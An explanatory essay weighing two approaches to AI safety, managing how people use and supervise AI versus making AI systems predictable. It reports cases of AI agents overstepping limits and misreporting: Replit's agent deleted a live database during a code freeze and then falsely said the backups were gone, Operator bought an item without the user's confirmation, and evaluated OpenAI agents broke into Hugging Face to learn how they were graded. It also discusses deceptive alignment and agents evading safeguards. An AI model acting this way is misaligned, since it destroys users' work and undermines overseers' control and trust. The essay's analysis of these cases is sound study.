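# Managing how people use advanced AI or making AI systems more predictable: two strategies for AI safety

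## What the disagreement is about

People who work on AI safety disagree about where the harm from AI mostly starts, and so about where to put their effort. Some focus on the people who use AI systems, who can commit fraud with them, believe them when they are wrong, or fail to watch them while they work. This group wants better rules of use, tighter control of access and stronger supervision. Others focus on the technology, because AI systems sometimes do things that neither their developers nor their users expected. They want to make the systems' behaviour predictable enough to rely on. A third group argues that nobody can make a sufficiently capable AI system fully predictable, which would limit what the second strategy can achieve.

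Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "the AI". A model is the trained network that turns input into output. A system is the model plus its tools, permissions, interface, users and the organisation that runs it. An agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands, rather than only answering questions.

### The Replit deletion

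In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. Users describe a program in ordinary language and the agent writes, tests and publishes it, which is known as "vibe coding". On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the app's live database. SaaStr's own account puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

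When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). Other messages described panic at the sight of empty query results. A language model generated these messages in reply to an angry user, so they are poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also said that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin posted on 19 July that he had tried the restore function and it had worked.

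The public record is incomplete. The Stack points out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" overstates the status of a project he had quickly put together to test the product. The accounts also differ on the context of Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings in capital letters. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), a copy of a report by the news site The Register, places the remark beside a story of 4,000 invented people in a database. SaaStr ties the warnings to the freeze. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible.

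Somebody could have prevented the loss, or limited it, at four points:

1. The model's behaviour. According to The Stack, Replit's agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from the AI company Anthropic. A model that dependably followed a freeze instruction would not have issued the command. A model with a better grip on the limits of its own information would not have declared the backups gone.
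2. The agent's permissions. The development version of the app and the live version shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could write to it. With separate databases the same command would have wiped test data.
3. The user's checks. Lemkin believed the statement about the backups, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge it. Replit's quick-start guide, The Stack notes, said that a rollback covers database changes. This check could only have shortened the episode, though, because the data had already gone. To catch the command beforehand he needed an approval step that the agent could not skip, and he had only an instruction.
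4. The company's backups. These worked. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots of the code, the project files, the conversation with the agent and any connected database.

Someone who wants predictable AI tries to change the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to manage use works on the user's checks, and usually on permissions and backups as well, since all of these assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing. Replit's response followed the second pattern. SaaStr reports that, within 72 hours, Masad had announced separate databases, better restore functions, a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code, and access for the agent to Replit's documentation. All of these change the system without changing the model. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database, so a repeat of the July command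 should now affect the test copy.

That mostly supports managing use, but the freeze is a harder case, because a freeze that exists only as an instruction to the model depends entirely on how reliably the model follows instructions. Lemkin reported that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after he had complained that there was no way to enforce one, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would solve the problem.

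Permissions are also harder to assign to one camp than they look. Separate databases make the *system* more predictable, because everyone can say in advance that the live data will survive, and they do this without making the *model* any more predictable at all. A call for "predictable AI" is therefore ambiguous until its author says which of the two is meant. (Some researchers go further and deny that safety is a property of models in the first place.)

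### Four senses of "unpredictable"

The word covers several different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the next.

An agent may give different results when someone runs the same task again, such as approving a claim in the morning and refusing an identical one after lunch. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from the share of successful runs *p*, and averaging over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in half its runs of each task scores 0, one that succeeds in 90% scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. They deliberately give consistent failure a high score because the measure is meant to show how well a user can predict the next run's outcome, and they score accuracy separately.

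Odd responses to unfamiliar input are a different problem. An agent may respond consistently to the requests its developers tested, but go wrong when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a database returns its columns in a new order. Rabanser and colleagues call resistance to such changes robustness. The Replit deletion may be a failure of robustness, if the empty query results really did trigger it, but the source for that seems to be the agent's own explanation.

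Developers cannot anticipate every failure. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent passes every test, runs well for a year, and then starts double-booking operating theatres in the week the clocks change, because two pieces of software interact in a way no one had considered. It might make the same mistake on every run, so a consistency test would not flag it. However often developers sample repeated runs and rephrased requests, they cannot write a test for a failure they have not thought of. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right, might help. If the agent's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, a person gets a warning even about a fault that no developer foresaw.

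A capable agent can also reach a foreseeable goal by surprising means. Rabanser and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf, which skipped the step where the user should have confirmed a purchase and bought the item anyway. Before the deletion, Lemkin complained that his agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The apparent aim was clear in both cases. The user wanted shopping done or a working app, and the agent achieved that, or appeared to, in a way the user would have forbidden if he had thought of it. Such surprises plausibly become more common as agents become more capable, since they have more ways to reach a goal.

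The deletion was a kind of failure that was easy to predict. A database administrator's first worries would include an agent with write access to a live database one day destroying it. Lemkin did not predict when this would happen, and probably no one could have, but separating the databases only required knowing that it might.

### Four ways harm runs through people

The simplest case is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by faking a politician's voice or automating fraudulent emails. The system may work exactly as designed.

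Over-reliance involves no bad intent. A person believes or follows the output when they should not, as Lemkin did with the claim about the backups. The problem involved both the model's error and his trust in it, and a test of the model alone would have found only the error.

Failed supervision differs from over-reliance in that it concerns control, not belief. A supervisor has to notice what the system is doing, judge it, and be able to stop or correct it. Lemkin gave repeated orders during the freeze, so he was not complacent, but he had no switch to enforce them and found out about the deletion only after it had happened. In other cases the switch exists, but nobody is checking what the system does. In mid-2026, Masad said in Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself* that most engineers no longer look at the code, that his own engineers read it only when it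 is about to go live, and that Replit is increasingly automating that review too. He sells the product, which is a reason to discount the "most" somewhat.

Some effects appear only across many users or many agents. Masad gives a small example in the same interview. He blames frequent outages at GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, on the number of agents now submitting work to it. Each submission is harmless by itself, so testing a single agent would not reveal the problem, and one user could not prevent it by being careful.

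### Accidents, misuse and structure

An older approach divides AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes it as the prevailing approach at the time. Misuse risks involve people using AI unethically, and in the clearest cases maliciously, while accident risks involve AI systems behaving in unintended ways. These categories correspond roughly to the two strategies. Analysts of misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can be used to heal or kill, and analysts of accidents looked to machine-learning engineers.

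Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the scheme missed a great deal because it focuses on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI. They give the example of European railways before the First World War. By one account, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, so railways that ran as intended helped cause the war. They also compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set off the slide.

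AI can change the structure, for example by making it easier to track another country's hidden nuclear missiles, which would put pressure on that country to strike early in a crisis. Structure can also shape the AI, as it did when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They did so because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Commentators first blamed brittle computer vision, but a more predictable vision system would not have saved the victim.

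In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that people should stop using those two terms without caveats when they discuss existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger of human extinction or something close to it. Neither term covers negligence or the incentives behind it. He argued that calling a disaster an "accident" excuses those who build and deploy a dangerous technology when they should have known better. In his words, "failing to predict the particular failure mode encountered is no excuse." "Misuse" is misleading because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expected ordinary selfishness instead, with people accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

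Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that "accident" does imply blame when the word is applied to a deployed product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that removes blame, since it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Shah granted that "accident" does convey a lack of blame outside the deployment of products. Krueger called this a good point but still objected that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives steadily push developers to be less careful.

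Shah seems right about the word, but Krueger's reservation is what matters for choosing a strategy, because "be more careful" is weak advice for an engineer in the same position as Uber's. In the same thread, Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, defended a narrower distinction between an AI system that does what its designers intended and one that does something they never wanted. He agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover every case, and gave the example of a war in which both sides' AI systems follow orders and humanity dies in the crossfire.

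A commenter on a related post set out a finer scale from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of a side effect), negligence (a risk one should have known about) and, at the bottom, accident. People could argue about which level applies to the Replit case. A critic would point out that the product used a shared database even though its maker advertised it as the safest place for vibe coding. A defender would answer that the agent was nine months old and the customer was trying it out. Neither argument depends on how well anyone could have predicted the model's behavior.

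### Which should come first

The related post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Whittlestone wrote with a colleague, treats structure as a lens for looking at any risk, so asking what proportion of AI risk is structural makes little sense. One can instead ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk compared with other interventions. The same reasoning applies to people and models. For the July deletion, the useful question is which change would have improved safety the most for the effort, and that was probably the second database. Asking whether the deletion was "really" the fault of Lemkin, Replit or the model has no useful answer.

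Staff, money and political attention are limited, and a good researcher who spends a year making models more predictable can't spend it on access controls or on training supervisors. David Johnston, commenting under Krueger's post, leaned towards managing how people use AI. He wrote that solving the technical problem of getting AI to do what its designers want would deal with accidents but leave structural risk unchanged. To reduce structural risk, it seemed more important to him to find out which actions are dangerous and stop people from taking them. The obvious reply is that stopping people requires somebody to know what the system will do when they use it.

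The two kinds of work also affect each other, though it is not obvious whether they help or hinder. A system that fails in known ways is easier to supervise, because the supervisor knows where to look. But when a system seldom fails, its supervisor has little reason to check it, and the habits that Masad describes among engineers may be an early example. Guardrails can give researchers more time to work on models, or remove the commercial pressure to do that work. The conflict is sharper with misuse. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably leave deliberate attacks out of their definition of reliability, so an agent could score near the top on all their measures and still work as dependably for a fraudster as for anyone else.

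## The case for managing how people use and oversee AI

The best-known argument for managing use starts from deliberate misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made it in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter. They thought nearly everyone in the field assumed, usually without saying so, that developers can build safety into a model and testers can then check for it. Companies were spending heavily on attacking their own models before release, and policymakers were looking for the amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expected limited results from both, because people usually can't tell whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it, where and for what. They are not indifferent to how models behave, and Kapoor helped develop the consistency measure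 in the paper by Rabanser and colleagues.

### The missing context

The argument is mainly about misuse, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what someone does with it. The same text can be an advertisement or the first step of a fraud.
2. The person making the request chooses what the model sees, so an attacker can leave out whatever would reveal the purpose.
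3. The model therefore lacks the information that separates a harmful request from a harmless one, and better training does not supply it.
4. A developer who makes the model decide anyway gets errors in both directions. It helps some attackers and refuses some honest users.
5. The main defences therefore belong outside the model, at the places where attackers put its output to use.

Someone might ask a model for a short, friendly email telling an employee that her project deadline has moved and that she should open the attached schedule today. A manager with a real schedule would make the same request as an attacker writing a phishing email. The harm in the phishing email is in the attachment, which the attacker adds later and the model never sees. The model could only be sure of refusing the attacker by refusing to write emails at all, which legitimate users such as marketing departments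 would not accept.

None of this requires a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break the rules its developer trained it to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that jailbreaks were potentially fixable, and some leading models now seem much harder to jailbreak than others. A model that nobody could jailbreak would still write the email about the schedule. The defences that help are spam filters, lists of malicious web addresses, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the text.

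Their other examples have the same structure. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones, so a model that refused to write anything false would hardly slow the propagandist down. With biological weapons, they argue that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism safely and spreading it. Most of the questions that come up are ordinary biology. This example has probably held up less well than the other two, because a model that can work out why a culture died offers more than a search engine does.

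In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against giving the model more context to help it judge intent. To do this well, they wrote, a model would need extensive access to users' personal information. That would break the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires, and it would create a new store of data for attackers to steal. They prefer to have the company that hosts the model review an account's past activity. An analyst who has hundreds of queries, and perhaps a real attack to match them against, knows far more than a model looking at one message.

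Agents complicate the second step. The 2025 essay describes an attack in several stages, in which the attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, writes the emails and uses the stolen passwords. The attacker's code calls the model for one stage at a time, so the incriminating combination exists only in that code. But if the attacker hands the whole job to a single agent, the profiles, emails and passwords end up in one record, and a well-trained model would have grounds to refuse. The attacker can split the job again, but then has to coordinate the stages, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

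### When it makes sense to refuse everyone

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejected their general claim. He wrote that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and he thought blanket statements that rule out either were unhelpful. This conclusion, which he called "boring", is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't settle which measures belong at which level.

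Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. They said the same of copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent as well, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model cannot detect whether the person consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block nudity altogether, since honest users would lose fairly little.

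That correction weakens the third step of their argument more than they acknowledge. A developer can set a sensible rule without knowing the context of any particular request. Let *p* be the share of requests of some type that come from people who would do harm with the answer, *H* the extra harm the answer would make possible, and *B* what an honest user loses by a refusal. Refusing every request of that type is better when

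*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Suppose one request in 10,000 for a persuasive business email comes from a fraudster, the email enables £1,000 of extra harm, and an honest user would lose £1 by going without it. The expected harm is 10 pence per request and the expected benefit is almost £1, so the model should write the email. Now suppose the request is for detailed steps to make a known pathogen spread more easily. The share of bad actors could be just as small, but if giving one of them the answer adds even £1 billion of expected harm, the average is £100,000 per request. The model should probably refuse, although nearly everyone asking is honest. Genuine researchers then need another way to get the information, such as access after an identity check, which is a measure outside the model.

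Under this rule, Narayanan and Kapoor's position is stronger for persuasive writing, news summaries, most programming and homework, where refusals would block many honest uses and each harmful use does limited damage. O'Keefe's is stronger where the damage could be enormous or there are few honest uses. Refusals also work better when the developer keeps control of the model, because people who can download a model can often retrain it to comply.

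Narayanan and Kapoor put over-reliance, such as trusting a model's mistaken advice, outside the scope of their 2024 essay and said that studying models makes sense for that problem. They cited an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which found that most of the models it tested gave wrong answers to questions about elections at high rates. The essay's title is therefore broader than its argument, which is strong for misuse but, as they said, applies less strongly to accidents.

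### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, extends the claim to accidents. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts published a week earlier. Dobbe's criticism draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how accidents happen in complex systems run by software. Nancy Leveson, its leading figure, defines it as the management of hazards through analysis, design and management.

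System safety treats the users and the organisation as part of the system. Dobbe noted that the International AI Safety Report's glossary describes a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter, and leaves out the user. The glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs. He objected that such definitions lead people to overlook remedies such as training requirements, operating protocols and bans on particular uses.

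Dobbe's central point, which comes from Leveson, is that reliability and safety are different. When most accidents came from a part breaking, engineers could treat reliability as a stand-in for safety. But accidents also happen when every part works. His example is face recognition, which gets more accurate every year and so lets a malicious operator single people out more reliably. This is a case of misuse, and the Uber crash, in which the sensors worked, better illustrates the point about accidents.

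Reliability isn't strictly necessary for safety either. Dobbe points to AI weather forecasts in aviation, which are sometimes wrong without aircraft crashing, because forecasters update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. The example is a good one, but it depends on pilots knowing what a bad forecast looks like and roughly how bad it can get, which Dobbe doesn't mention. If a forecast failed in ways that no pilot had trained for, the rest of the system would give much less protection. A system can cope with an unreliable part more easily when people know how the part tends to fail.

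Dobbe recommends that designers start with the harm to prevent in a particular setting and work down to what each part of the system must do. At Replit, a team might have started from the requirement that no customer ever permanently loses live data. That would lead to separate databases, tested backups, and a requirement that the model obey a freeze, as one safeguard among several.

Dobbe argues against blaming users for AI malfunctions, which managing use can seem to do. He criticises the International AI Safety Report for describing malfunctions in terms of what users did or did not intend. Once developers know that a kind of malfunction happens, he argues, it is foreseeable, and those who build or deploy the system are responsible for preventing it. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine they had little power to control, much as the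 front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Dobbe's conclusion is more radical than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Software has no physical limits, so companies keep adding functions and patching the problems that result, until nobody fully understands the product. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe regards general-purpose AI as its extreme case. For many safety-critical tasks, he would rather build something simpler that engineers can analyse than use general-purpose AI. His advice on managing AI in these tasks is therefore to choose a more predictable system.

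### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 Knight Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology", sets out the broader worldview behind this case. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades, while people and institutions stayed in charge. The essay describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and adds that this "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

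Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for accidents. They expect the market to provide much of the incentive for safety, with regulation filling the gaps. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, was leading the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise had lost its licence and was about to close. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety contributed to commercial success. That's plausible, but these are only a few companies in an industry where crashes are visible and easy to blame on someone. They concede that social media turned out differently, because harm there is hard to trace to a product. Uber also sold its unit only after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

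On misuse, they repeat the argument about context and add that AI also helps defenders. A company can use the same tools as an attacker to look for holes in its own software before the attacker does.

"AI as Normal Technology" is more sceptical about misalignment, a system's steady pursuit of something its developers or users did not intend. It calls the catastrophic version a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled that out. The paper argues that measurement cannot settle the risk of nuclear war in the same way, because the outcome is not yet determined.

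Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations would catch a misaligned system early. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system any power. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down, and it would never get to make important decisions. This argument holds only if a system's behaviour in small matters predicts its behaviour in large ones. It would fail for a system that behaved well in tests and badly once it had power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Defenders can inspect a model's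 internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and fall back on the same defences outside the model that they need against human attackers.

Their account of control is the most practical part of the essay. They describe two extremes. One is to rely on alignment and leave every safety decision to the AI system while it runs. The other is to have a person approve each action, which gives up most of the benefit of automation. The person then starts approving everything, or a less careful competitor wins. They think most useful control lies in between. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, it might look like this:

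- Least privilege: the agent can pay suppliers on an approved list but can't add new ones.
- A circuit breaker: payments stop automatically once the day's total passes a limit.
- Reversibility: the bank holds each payment for a day, so that a clerk can cancel it.
- Escalation: the agent passes unusual invoices to a person.
- Auditing: an accountant tests the agent before it starts work and checks a sample of payments every quarter.

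Like Replit's separate databases, these safeguards work without anyone knowing which invoice the agent will get wrong. This is probably the best argument for managing use when a model is unpredictable. Managing use helps less with failures that nobody thought to guard against.

### What changed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan both defended and revised these views in 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of what they had said about jobs and the economy but did not share their relative calm about safety. He worried that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers do not foresee, and he thought this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

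The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) replies by separating two arguments that readers often merge. It argues that AI will probably affect jobs slowly because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Criminals don't face that delay, so its argument about misuse depends instead on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. It favours strengthening society's defences over trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. It also acknowledges that the transition won't be smooth by default, that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and that the US government is poor at the coordination this approach requires.

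The events of that summer were harder to fit into the framework. Hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. No user had asked for this, and OpenAI had not released the agents to the public. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged three mistakes in their earlier essay. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, and they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI progress is, which led them to underestimate how fast models could improve in areas such as hacking. In 2024 they had rated the additional risk from freely downloadable models as low for automated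 vulnerability detection, a central hacking skill, but by September 2026 they were calling AI-driven hacking an urgent risk.

They still regard the incidents as primarily a security failure, and they say that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They think an extra dollar does more good when spent on AI control (security measures for AI agents) than on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

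The mistake about precautions matters most. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to take precautions mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. By their own account, OpenAI then failed to use methods that already existed, though few companies seem to have more money or expertise to apply them. They reasonably conclude that companies need stronger standards and incentives. But this moves their position from partly predicting that organisations will control their agents towards arguing that they should. They have also changed their technical claim. They previously held that no breakthroughs were required, but now write that controlling agents is "not a solved problem" and needs new research, though they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up.

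They say the incidents also support their claim that dangerous behaviour shows up early, while agents are still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they do. The incidents are consistent with that claim but support it only weakly, because an agent that hid its behaviour well would be missing from the record.

### Keeping the power and time to intervene

Managing use works only if people can still step in. Someone has to notice the problem while there is time to act, have the access and authority to stop the system, and be willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can arrange this. They accept that AI's abilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this must give AI systems more power, because power comes from permissions, money and access, which people can withhold. They also expect people working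 with AI to match AI working alone on most important tasks. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep people in charge of the rest.

This optimism rests partly on a prediction that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it does, an agent could persuade its supervisors to approve actions they should block. Experiments have since found language models more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. Listeners give up little by changing an opinion, so these results don't settle the prediction, but they make it seem less likely.

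Critics doubt that people will hold on to this power. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that control without alignment is enough and that society can set "speculative" risks aside. The asteroid comparison is vulnerable because an asteroid's path does not depend on what anyone decides. The danger from misaligned AI looks more like that of nuclear war, since it depends on how companies train their systems and what they let them do.

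Competition is one reason for doubt. A columnist for NDTV Profit wrote in October 2026 that firms which delegate more to agents may beat those that don't, and that people may keep the authority to intervene but lose the practical ability to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that a company whose staff approve every action will lose to a less safe competitor. The same pressure could weaken monitoring and auditing, which also cost money and slow things down. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled agents make expensive mistakes, and that regulators can stop companies from cutting corners. The first point is fairly convincing when mistakes are frequent and the company bears the cost, but much less so when they are rare and mainly harm others.

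Narayanan takes the pressure to automate seriously but regards automation as a choice. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much AI research aims to replace human work and too little aims to build tools that make people and teams more capable. More such tools would presumably leave more people in a position to intervene.

The other reason for doubt is that a sufficiently capable agent might try to get round a safeguard that stood between it and its goal. Most of the controls on the invoice agent come from fields where a machine, such as a pump, may break but doesn't try to evade safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got past limits that OpenAI set. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the AI safety community as expecting agents to learn to reason covertly as they improve, and losses of control to become more common and more damaging.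 If that happens, supervisors will be less likely to notice a problem, and missing one will do more harm. Kapoor and Narayanan turn to computer security partly because it has long experience with intelligent opponents, but those opponents were human and worked at human speed.

One control on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 list could help with speed. Simpler, more reliable AI systems would monitor more capable, less reliable ones and call in a person when something looked wrong. Someone would first have to build a supervising system whose behaviour people could count on.

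## The case for making AI systems more predictable

A good forecast of an AI system's failures can help a supervisor catch many more of them. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices a day, 10 of which are wrong, and an accountant has time to check 50. If she picks at random, she will catch one bad invoice every two days on average. If she used a forecast to pick the 50 riskiest invoices, and 7 of the 10 bad ones were among them, she would catch 7 a day for the same work. Supporters of predictable AI want researchers to put much more effort into producing such forecasts and building systems that are easier to forecast.

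The fullest statement of this view is *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a paper by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, with José Hernández-Orallo as senior author. They submitted it to a journal in 2023 and published a revised version in January 2026. The paper argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, because trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on it.

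### Predicting success, not every step

Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars, A to F, each of which handles 62.5% of its journeys properly. Car A has trouble on winding roads and car B in fog. Both conditions affect C and D, while E and F fail in patterns that neither condition explains. An ordinary performance test would rate all six the same. But the owner of car A can check a map and take the train when the road winds, whereas the owner of car E, as far as she can tell, faces a 37.5% chance of trouble on every trip.

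They want to predict "validity", their term for how well things turn out, which can cover correctness, safety, fairness, cost or some mixture. Traditional software verification aims for systems that are provably right on every input, a goal they consider no longer feasible for general-purpose AI. Machine learning usually settles for systems that are right on average. They propose systems that are *predictably* right, so that someone can say beforehand which tasks will go well. Even a fragile system can then be useful, as long as people use it only for those tasks.

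Forecasters try to predict the result of an AI system's work without predicting every step, since many different sequences of steps can lead to a good result. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, not when it will brake. To predict each manoeuvre, a forecaster would also have to predict what other drivers and pedestrians will do, and much of that is effectively chance. Sometimes people even want surprises, as when they ask a model to write a wedding invitation.

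However, a forecast that leaves out the steps can miss a failure. OpenAI's Operator bought an item without waiting for the user to confirm, which would have counted as a success under a forecast that covered only whether the shopping got done. The measure of validity has to include how the system does a task wherever that matters, and someone has to anticipate those cases.

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the error that remains after the best available forecaster has done its work:

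*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)]

Here *p̂* is the forecast, *v* is what actually happens, and *S* is a penalty for bad forecasts. E is the average over tasks, systems and users, and the minimum is over a chosen family of forecasters with limited resources. A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, which gives the lowest possible average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

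A forecaster who knows only how winding the road is can predict car A well, but would also need to know about the fog to predict car C. Whether a system is predictable therefore always depends on the forecaster's information and resources. A proof that nobody can fully predict a capable AI system would not rule out the programme, which requires only enough prediction for the decision at hand.

The forecaster may be a person, the system itself or a separate model. It can use facts about the task, the system and the user, such as that fog is coming, that a stronger model failed on the same question, or that a passenger gets carsick. Some forecasts are made before the system runs. Others are made after it produces an output but before anyone acts on it, which is easier but too late to prevent harm that happens during the run.

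### Why control might depend on prediction

By control, Zhou and colleagues mean that people can halt a system whenever they need to, overrule what it decides and put right what it does. Their argument that this requires predictability goes roughly like this:

1. A supervisor cannot examine everything a system does, or cannot do it in time.
2. She therefore needs to know which cases require her attention before the harm happens.
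3. Knowing this amounts to forecasting when the system will fail.
4. Without the forecast, her presence gives everyone a false sense of security.

They quote Beck and colleagues, who called predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control of artificial intelligence". Their own example is a driver who is supposed to take over from the car in difficult conditions. If she can't foresee those conditions early enough, having her there may even make things worse.

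This is convincing for the supervision of individual cases, but too strong as a claim about control in general. Replit's separate databases rest only on coarse predictions: that the agent may some day issue a destructive command, and that it has no other route to the live data. A team can rely on predictions like these where it can afford to forbid a whole class of actions. A hospital that uses an agent to draft prescriptions can't forbid it to draft prescriptions, so someone has to tell the dangerous drafts from the rest. (Whether people use such forecasts well is a separate problem, and the early evidence is not encouraging.)

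### A second model that forecasts failures

The most developed way to get forecasts is to train a second model, called an assessor, on records of where the first one succeeded and failed. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which four versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, tidied up messy data. The assessor rejected any task that it gave less than a 1% chance of success. Without it, the models would have got 552 of every 1,000 tasks right and 448 wrong. The assessor removed about 206 of the failures and only 8 of the successes, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 69%. About 242 wrong answers still got through.

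A later method, ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), covers far more kinds of task. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of a paper in *Nature*, says that ordinary benchmarks score a model without explaining its failures or reliably predicting how it will do on new tasks. ADeLe rates each task on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or quantitative reasoning it demands. The assessor then learns how well a particular model handles different combinations of these demands.

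Zhou and colleagues report ADeLe results for 15 language models on 20 benchmarks. They use AUROC, which measures how often the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The assessor averaged 0.84, and 0.81 on kinds of task that were missing from its training data. Its probabilities were also accurate, differing from actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and two on unfamiliar ones.

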